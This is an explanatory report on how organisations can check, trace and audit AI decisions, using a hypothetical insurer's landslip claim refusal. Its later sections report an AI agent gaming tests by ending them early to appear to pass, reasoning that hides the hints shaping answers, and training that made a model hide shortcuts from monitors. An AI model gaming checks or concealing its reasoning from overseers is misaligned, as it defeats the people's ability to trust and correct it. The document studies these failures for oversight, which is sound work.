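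The same correlation limits what a larger panel can add. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*),

which is about 2.2 for the nine models and could never exceed 2.6 however many similar models joined them. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one.

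Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them and found that ambiguity explained less than 15% of the shortfall. People's errors were also less alike than the models' errors. By the same measure, the human answers were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, so a person is probably a more independent second checker than another model.

Larger studies have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.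 Buying the checker from a second supplier therefore helps less than an insurer might expect, and may help less still as models improve. When the study used one model's answers to mark the others, the less accurate models looked better than they were, because the marker accepted wrong answers that it shared.

The overlap is even greater for rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of 15 small models, found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, so 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Looking for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either, because an error that several models make consistently leaves no contradiction to find (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

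Bloomfield and Rushby hold that there is no feasible way to confirm that two components fail independently. That is true at the failure rates they consider, such as one in 100 million for a pair of components that each fail once in 10,000 times. If each checker misses 5% of errors, the insurer can measure the overlap by running both on 1,000 errors that its auditors have already found. Independent checkers would both miss about two or three of them, while checkers as alike as Kohli's models would both miss about 21. The insurer would learn very little from the same test on serious errors, because there are only about 100 a year.

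### Letting the tool decline

If no checker can determine whether a decision is right, the tool can abstain when it is likely to be wrong. This requires a confidence score for each decision and a threshold below which the claim goes to a person. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the claims the tool decides, but sends more claims to people.

Suppose the least confident 5% of the insurer's decisions contain half of the errors, and the least confident 20% contain four-fifths of them.

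| Claims passed to people | Claims the tool decides | Errors among those | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 21,800 | 2.2% |
| Least confident 5% | 950,000 | 10,900 | 1.1% |
| Least confident 20% | 800,000 | 4,360 | 0.5% |

At 20 minutes a claim, deciding the claims in the second row would take about ten people working full time, and those in the third about forty. If these people decided 90% of the 50,000 claims in the second row correctly, they would add 5,000 errors, for a total of 15,900, still well below 21,800. But if the confidence score were no better than chance, passing 5% of claims to people would remove only 5% of the tool's errors.

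The best threshold depends on severity. If the scores are accurate, the insurer should pass a claim to a person whenever

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If a review costs £20 and an error costs £400, the threshold is 95%. If the error would leave a family homeless and the insurer puts its cost at £100,000, the threshold is 99.98%. By the rule of three, showing that such a high score is accurate would take about 15,000 tests without a failure, so it is simpler to have a person review all such refusals.

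### Do models know when they are wrong?

An AI model's confidence score gives some indication of whether its answer is right, but it is not reliable enough to take at face value. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were better calibrated, but their confidence scores did not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than those of older agents.

Agreement between models is another possible score. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and right on 90.9% of those. A system that answered only the unanimous questions would cut its error rate from 28% to 9%, but would leave about two-thirds of the questions unanswered. Agreement was informative, but much less so than it looks, because nine independent models that all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time.

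Asking one model repeatedly is weaker evidence. In the study of numerical estimates, 30 answers from the same small model were typically equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones, because the repeated answers shared the same error. A tool that refuses a landslip claim 30 times out of 30 may be misreading the clause every time. Hard cases are a particular concern, because earlier work cited by Kohli found that judge models' confidence was poorly calibrated on the questions that divided people.

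### Guarantees from past errors

Conformal methods turn a system's past errors into a guarantee, and they work even if the system's own confidence is unreliable. Suppose the insurer's tool also estimates repair costs, and the insurer wants a range that contains the true cost 95% of the time. The simplest method has four steps:

1. Choose 999 past claims at random, leaving out any that engineers used to train the tool.
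2. For each one, calculate the gap between the tool's estimate and the true cost.
3. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest and take the 950th. Suppose it is £1,500.
4. For each new claim, report the estimate plus or minus £1,500.

If the new claim comes from the same mix as the other 999, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the true cost is within the range. This is true regardless of how the tool works.

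The insurer can use the range to decide when the tool should abstain. If it wants a surveyor to visit whenever repairs cost more than £10,000, it can pay automatically when the whole range is below that figure and pass the claim to a person otherwise. But the 95% is an average over all claims, and the rate may be lower among those paid automatically. If the insurer paid 40% of claims that way and all the misses fell among them, the range would be wrong for 12.5% of those payments. The insurer should therefore check a random sample of the automatic payments. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate for all automatic payments was below 1%.

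### Why the guarantee can fail on rare claims

Most of the 999 claims are of common types, so common claims largely determine the £1,500. Landslip repairs are much harder to estimate. Suppose the range contains the true cost for 95.2% of common claims but only 75% of rare ones. The overall figure is

0.99 × 95.2% + 0.01 × 75% = 95.0%.

The guarantee holds overall, but the range is wrong for 2,500 rare claims a year instead of the 500 you would expect from a 95% guarantee. If rare types rose to 10% of claims in a wet winter, the share of all claims with a correct range would fall to 93.2% because the mix of claims would have changed.

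The remedy is to run the method separately for each group. Each group then has its own 95% guarantee, which holds even if the mix of groups changes. But each group needs its own past claims with known costs, at least 19 for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, only an unlimited range satisfies the guarantee.

Nineteen claims are enough to calculate a 95% range, but the result is unstable because it depends on the single largest gap. The 95% is an average over all the samples of 19 that the insurer might have drawn, and there is a 14% chance that the range from a given sample will contain the true cost less than 90% of the time. With 199 claims, the range will usually contain the true cost within about three percentage points of 95% of the time. Collecting 199 claims for each of 50 rare types would take 9,950 claims, almost all the rare claims the insurer receives in a year.

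Pooling the 50 types would require far fewer claims, but the guarantee would then apply only to rare claims as a whole, and the rate for landslips could again fall well below 95%. The insurer also cannot avoid the problem by asking for a guarantee for each individual claim, because without further assumptions about the data, any method that provides one will give ranges too wide to be useful.

Separate ranges also affect how many claims the tool can settle by itself. If the range for landslips were plus or minus £8,000, any estimate above £2,000 would go to a person, so the tool would settle few landslip claims. The insurer must also be able to tell which group a claim belongs to when it arrives. If the tool files a landslip as ordinary subsidence, the claim will get the narrower range for subsidence, and the insurer may pay it automatically.

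## What records make an output traceable?

Even good checks miss some errors. To find out what happened when a customer disputes a decision, the insurer needs a trace, which is the linked record of what led to that output. The insurer must have kept the right records and linked them to that decision, and it must be able to show that nobody has altered them.

### One disputed claim

Suppose the insurer's tool refuses a landslip claim on 14 March and an employee approves the refusal. In October the customer complains that the slope moved while the policy was in force. The insurer can reconstruct the decision only if it kept seven kinds of record.

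| Record | Contents | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim form and photographs, exactly as the tool received them | Software had shrunk a photograph until the crack was invisible |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the tool read, and the version of each document | The tool read last year's policy wording |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact identifiers for the model and its instructions | The supplier had replaced the model two days earlier |
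| Settings | Degree of randomness, length limit, optional features in use | The length limit had cut off part of the policy |
| Tool calls | Each request to other software, with the reply | A search for ground movement used the wrong postcode |
| Output | The decision and reasons as the tool first wrote them | The tool had recommended a survey |
| Human edits and approval | Who changed or approved the decision, when, and what they saw | The employee saw only a summary |

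Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar investigation at an imaginary bank whose AI assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version, instructions and settings were active, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. The date alone might not identify the version, because the bank had released the model to only some of its customers. They say that in many organisations this information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

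In a second scenario, an AI tool drafts doctors' notes and some patients' follow-up care is delayed. The investigators want to know how often doctors accepted drafts with few changes. The insurer should ask the same about its employee. If the log shows 200 approvals in one four-hour afternoon, the employee spent an average of little more than a minute on each, and an approval is weak evidence that the employee read the claim.

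### How identifiers join the records

Different programs produce these records, so the insurer needs a way to link them. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, gives each request a trace identifier. Each step in handling the request, called a span, carries the trace identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it.

The landslip decision might have trace identifier T7. Span A covers the whole decision, span B covers retrieving the policy, and span C covers calling the model. B and C both have A as their parent. If the model call triggers a search of ground-movement data, the search becomes span D, with C as its parent. A program can collect every span marked T7 and rebuild the sequence, even if the steps ran on different computers.

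OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details of a model call, such as its settings, tools and the amount of text processed. They have separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, which can differ if the program asks for "the latest version". The text of prompts and answers may be sensitive, so the conventions leave it out unless the operator chooses to record it. An insurer that kept this default could see from its records that its tool had read 4,000 words of a policy in two seconds, but couldn't check which passages it had read.

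A trace also tends to end when the software finishes. If the employee approves the refusal two days later in another program, the insurer needs the same claim number in both records to connect the approval to T7.

The system's own history needs records too. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its use, and gives approvals and exceptions the same status as technical events. They have published a Python library for it. If trace T7 shows that the tool used prompt version 41, the audit trail can show who approved it, based on which test results, and for what purpose. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* extends the links to training, with one identifier for the process that built the model and others for the datasets that went into it. An insurer that rents its model will have only part of this history, because the supplier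 holds the rest.

No international standard for AI logs is finished yet. The main candidate, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in spring 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development. An earlier draft, which appears in *Artificial intelligence* from the European standards body CEN, requires logs to link related events where this is technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. It lets organisations choose which events to log according to that risk, so two insurers could follow the draft and keep quite different records of a landslip claim.

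### Can an auditor reach a verdict?

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions of what an auditor needs to judge an AI agent's action after the event. They apply to the landslip claim as follows.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | A gap that would leave it unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a search but not the postcode |
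| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a guard blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log has no field for human approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the program that sent the refusal but not the one that requested it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a sign |

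The third dimension affects whether an auditor can check a rule at all. An auditor who checks a rule against a log can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that there is no way to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that there is never a way to tell if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve every refusal of a claim for an uninhabitable home. If its log has no approval field, the auditor cannot check any of the year's 2,000 such refusals, however many other events the log contains. The insurer should therefore write down its rules first, then choose the log fields needed to check them.

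This works only for rules that a program can check, such as "a person must approve the refusal." The framework offers no way to check a rule such as "the refusal must be fair."

Detailed records need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and then writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. If the insurer's tool made 20 calls per claim, Aegis would add about a sixth of a second. However, its inspections wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate the insurer would have 240,000 false alarms a year.

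The researchers also tried to recover missing information by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor could later work out which agent had written which part. In one test with all agent names removed, this method attributed text to the right agent 21% to 24% of the time, compared with 4% at most for the alternatives. That accuracy is still so low that an insurer could hardly use the method to settle a dispute.

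Nian and colleagues built all the tools in these tests themselves and have not yet fully audited a working system. They also don't say how complete a log must be to be good enough. The general aim has wider support, and the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

### Has anyone changed the record?

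The insurer has a reason to alter its log if the log shows that the insurer made a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a number calculated from a record, and each new record includes the hash of the one before.

Suppose three records describe the landslip decision: the tool read version 12 of the policy, it chose decision 2 (refuse), and employee 47 approved the refusal. A toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits.

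| Record | Original number | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 12 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy version | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2. Decision | 2 | 374 | 405 |
| 3. Approver | 47 | 641 | 602 |

Now suppose version 13 was the correct policy, and after the complaint a manager changes the first record to 13. Its hash becomes 13, but the second record still contains the old hash, 12, and the mismatch reveals the change. The manager could recalculate the whole chain, but it would then end in 602 instead of 641, so anyone who had kept the original final hash would know that something had changed. The insurer should therefore regularly send its latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor.

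With the toy hash, the manager could get back to 641 by also changing the approver's number to 86. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a system of this kind by tampering with a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions, and the hash chain by itself exposed nine of the changes. It missed the change to the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. The system also caught that change when it sealed events in batches of 100. But neither method could detect an operator who kept two complete logs and showed a different one to each party. To detect this, they published a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They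 consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone they both trust.

A hash chain cannot reveal that a record was never written. Suppose the tool also read a surveyor's report that supported the claim, but the logging software failed to record this. The three remaining records still produce 12, 374 and 641, so the chain looks intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system doesn't guarantee completeness. They suggest that special hardware could prove that the software handling the agent's actions is an unmodified, approved version, but they have not built this. It would make it harder, but not impossible, for an action to bypass the log.

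The insurer can look for missing entries in its log by comparing it with records that someone else keeps. If the supplier's bill lists 1,000,412 model calls and the log contains 1,000,000, 412 are missing. The document store may also have its own record that the tool opened the surveyor's report.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If someone investigates the refusal by giving the tool the same claim again, the tool may now approve it, for several reasons.

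The insurer may have updated its policy documents since March, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Recording the exact versions solves this problem only if the old versions still exist.

The model also chooses each token partly at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. Engineers can make it always choose the most likely token, or record the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws.

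Even then, rounding can change the result. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of addition. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice. Engineers can write software that always adds in the same order, though it usually runs more slowly.

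The simplest replay method plays back the model outputs and tool replies recorded in the log, without running the model. This reproduces the sequence exactly and can reveal a fault in the surrounding software, such as a program that turned "survey needed" into a refusal, but it gives no new information about the model.

The insurer can also rerun the model on the recorded documents and tool replies, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the model refuses the claim in 90 of 100 runs with last year's policy wording and in 5 of 100 with the current wording. That is strong evidence that the old wording affected the decision, and the test doesn't require any run to match the original output.

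Inference verification checks only whether the recorded output came from the recorded model. The verifier runs the model on the original prompt and the recorded answer to calculate the probabilities at every position in the answer. With the recorded seed, the verifier can repeat each random draw and compare the result with the recorded token. Rounding will cause a few mismatches, but a different model should cause many more. One mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, because the verifier always continues from the recorded text. The check can't show whether the refusal was right, and it requires access to the model's parameters, so an insurer that rents its model would have to rely on the supplier or an outside verifier.

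### Failures too rare to reproduce

Some failures happen by chance, and so seldom that rerunning the claim rarely reproduces them. If the tool wrongly refuses this claim once in 10,000 runs, the insurer would need about 30,000 reruns, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of seeing the refusal again. With a complete trace of the original run, the insurer can examine the failure without having to reproduce it.

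Someone with access to the model can then find where the answer went wrong. Suppose the recorded probabilities show that the model had a 1 in 5,000 chance of citing exclusion 7 of the policy, and that after citing it the model refuses the claim half the time. Multiplied, these give the rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can restart the model right after the words "exclusion 7" and generate 200 endings, of which about 100 should be wrong refusals. That gives them plenty of examples to study and a way to test whether a correction works. Without the trace, they might never have learned that exclusion 7 was involved.

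This is a reason to keep a full trace of every claim. Organisations often save money by keeping a random sample of traces, but a 1% sample would include only about one of the insurer's 100 serious errors a year. Software can be set to keep every trace that ends in a technical fault, but wrongly refusing a claim doesn't cause one. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists unusual inputs, and those outside the system's intended field, among the events that should trigger logging. That helps if the software classifies a landslip claim as unusual, but if it classifies the claim as ordinary subsidence, it will keep no extra detail.

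A single trace gives auditors something specific to look for in other traces, such as every refusal that cites exclusion 7, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the records to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to help monitor it once it is on the market and in use. The Act specifies the records' contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

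Article 19 covers providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, they must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep these logs with the records financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system.

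None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The insurer's tool would probably be exempt even in the EU, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not property claims.

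Six months would be too short for the landslip dispute, because the insurer could delete the March log in September and receive the complaint in October. In England, a customer normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, as Flux Point Studios notes, so an organisation could still have a full description of its system long after deleting every record of the decision.

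CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard from May 2026, would go further where harm is irreversible, requiring providers to keep logs until people could identify the harm and trace its cause. But the draft defines traceability as being able to confirm from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, whether an authority or the provider does the checking. Logs could meet that definition without showing how the tool came to refuse a particular landslip claim. CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

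### Privacy, cost and unread logs

A complete trace of an insurance claim may contain photographs of someone's home, bank details and medical reports. Keeping all of it for years conflicts with the principle in data protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution. They keep only hashes and basic details such as times in the hash chain, and store the sensitive content elsewhere in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so the insurer could let an auditor read three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The insurer can erase content by destroying its keys, which leaves the chain intact. Whether this counts as deletion under data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining details reveal. Bindschaedler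 and colleagues also leave the model's written reasoning out of the log, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models. That reasoning might have helped an investigator, although it doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its output.

Storage is a weaker objection. Their system used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, and took a median of 48 millionths of a second to write each event. If each of the insurer's million claims produced 20 events, a year's log would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Photographs and documents need far more space, but the insurer has to keep most of those anyway.

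Most traces never need to be read, but staff must be able to find the right one. Reading 20 million events at ten seconds each would take one person more than 30 years. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for a particular safety check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search by field in the structured log returned only the right one. The researchers designed both the failures and the searches, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

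Unread logs also don't help a customer who never complains. If a family accepts a wrong refusal, the trace of that decision will stay in storage until the insurer deletes it. Only an output audit is likely to find the error, because it selects claims whether or not anyone has complained.

### Proof drills

An organisation may not discover that its records are incomplete until a regulator asks for them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes practising regularly. In each drill, a team tries to reconstruct a recent case that AI influenced, within a fixed time, as a file that an independent reviewer can follow. The article suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses.

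The file has four parts:

1. The input, the output, any human edits and the action that followed, all with times.
2. The system in force at that moment, including the model version, instructions, settings and approvals for major changes.
3. The information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from.
4. The person responsible, the checks they made, monitoring results for the period and any later changes to the system.

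If the team can't produce the file, The Regulatory Review treats this as a sign of a gap that someone should fix and then test again, not as proof of wrongdoing. The article uses an imaginary company as its example and gives no results from real drills, so it is unclear how many organisations would pass.

The insurer should deliberately choose some landslip claims for its drills. If it ran one drill a month on a random claim, it would draw a rare type about once every eight years. Rare claims are also more likely to pass through unusual channels that the logging software does not cover, such as an email to a specialist.

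A few successful drills are limited evidence about the other claims. If 12 random drills all succeed, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it can reconstruct at least 78% of its claims. A single failure can be more informative. If it occurs because the log has no field for the policy version, the same gap affects all one million claims.

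## Do explanations show why a system got a hard case right or wrong?

A trace can show that the insurer's tool read the landslip clause before it refused a claim, but not whether the clause led to the refusal. Some explanations can show this, but a wrong explanation can be as convincing as a right one, and the best current methods account for only part of what a model does. Explanations are more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving why one decision went wrong.

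### Scores for parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output. One widely used method, SHAP, adds the parts one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose a landslip claim mentions that the slope moved gradually and that the garden wall was old. The tool has a 10% chance of refusing the claim if it mentions neither detail, 50% if it mentions only the gradual movement, 20% if it mentions only the old wall, and 90% if it mentions both.

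| Order of adding the details | Effect of gradual movement | Effect of old wall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual movement first | 40 points | 40 points |
| Old wall first | 70 points | 10 points |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 55 points | 25 points |

The scores add up to 80 points, the full rise from 10% to 90%. Some researchers test faithfulness by checking this total, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method passes trivially if it guarantees the total.

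Other tests change the input and measure how far the output's probability drops. Comprehensiveness is the drop when a tester removes the highest-scoring parts, and sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those parts. A faithful explanation should have a large drop on comprehensiveness and a small one on sufficiency. Suppose the insurer's explanation names only the gradual movement. Removing that detail cuts the chance of refusal by 70 points, which suggests that the movement was a reason for the refusal. Keeping the movement but removing the old wall also cuts the chance by 40 points, so the movement was not the whole reason.

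For images, the scores form a heat map over the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several ways of making these maps. One test replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. Another trained a model on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples. If a map barely changes in these tests, it can't be explaining what the original model learned. Simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the parameters were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model.

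The tests have limits too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image combined two objects and only one of them determined the label. A map that changes when the model changes may still highlight the wrong things.

Researchers who work on text still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that both common approaches are flawed. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, which may not predict what happens when a whole word disappears. Removing words gives the model a damaged text unlike anything in its training, and the damage itself may change the output. The paper proposes training the model on incomplete texts from the start. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*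 (2026) adds that one popular measure compares methods unfairly if their average scores differ.

Newer methods do better on these tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents one that accounts for how each generated word influences later ones. It beat the simpler versions in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by an average of 11%. The gain is real but modest, and the tests measured it by altering the input, which has the weaknesses just described.

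### Does the cited source support the claim?

A citation is an explanation that a reader can check. Its most obvious failure is to name a source that doesn't support the claim. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 legal questions to three research tools that retrieve legal documents and write answers based on them. The tools' makers had advertised protection against invented answers. Legal experts read each answer and counted it as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it.

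Between 17% and 33% of the answers were hallucinated. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of questions accurately. Many of the errors were hard to spot because the cited case was real. Westlaw's tool cited one Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented an old ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time, such as those on which courts disagree, but they were also common on general research questions.

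These tests took place between March and May 2024, and the products have changed since. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) advises caution for that reason and notes that the study did not cover the later products CoCounsel and Protégé. But the problem has not gone away. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

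Demir also tested what happens when no correct source is available, as is likely in an unusual case. Each of 5,314 questions asked which of several holdings (a court's rulings on a point of law) a passage was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, the classifier that returns only probabilities, did so in 30%, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the questions that had a correct holding. If the insurer's policy doesn't mention delivery drones, its tool may cite the nearest clause instead of reporting that no clause addresses them.

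*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing reports based on web searches, using 130 questions. The leading models' links worked at least 94% of the time, and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but a judge model found that the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

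Those figures may understate accuracy. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the source may not have been meant to support, and the judge counted unclear cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found much higher accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The paper itself examined a more basic problem and found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated.

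### Did the model use the source it cites?

A cited document can support a model's statement without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can answer without using the retrieved documents, then cite whichever one mentions Berlin. They call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

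An employee checking whether one refusal is right needs only the second condition, because they can read the clause and decide. Causal influence matters for predicting the next decision. Suppose the tool refuses landslip claims because most policies in its training data excluded gradual movement, then cites the relevant clause of the customer's policy. Its citations will be correct for every standard policy, but it may also refuse a claim under a rare policy that covers gradual movement.

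Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation by adding a short phrase from a model's answer to a document the model had not cited, then asking the question again. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant to the question and 12% of the time if it was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and counted all answers, including those that did not repeat the statement. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations moved this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based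 on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further by rewarding right answers were no better. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

The planting test shows that a model chooses some citations by matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Deleting the cited document doesn't settle this either, because *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that models can produce plausible text from memory when a source is missing. Changing what the source says and rerunning the claim is more informative, and the insurer could do this with its old and current policy wordings. If the tool refused the claim just as often when an edited policy covered gradual movement, the clause it cited was probably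 not the reason.

### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and it often looks like an account of how they reached the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether it is one. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly affected it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

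In the accompanying paper, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that the reasoning was less faithful on the harder of two sets of questions. The rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints was 44% lower on that set. The explanations were therefore less informative on the harder questions, where users would most want them, although Anthropic has released many newer models since.

The problem also appears without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both to "Is A bigger than B?" and to "Is B bigger than A?", with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording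 it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

Incomplete reasoning can still be good evidence. According to Naru News, OpenAI researchers studied an AI agent that sometimes cheated by ending software tests early to appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these attempts, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. The insurer learns something important if its tool writes "the claimant probably won't appeal", but much less if the tool writes nothing of the kind.

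Training can remove evidence of shortcuts from a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

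Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have reported a 10% improvement. An insurer that penalised its tool for writing bad reasons could be misled in the same way.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

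Written reasoning is another output of the model, so some researchers examine the computation directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second, more readable model that imitates it. The readable model consists of features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output, then checked these results by altering some features in the original model.

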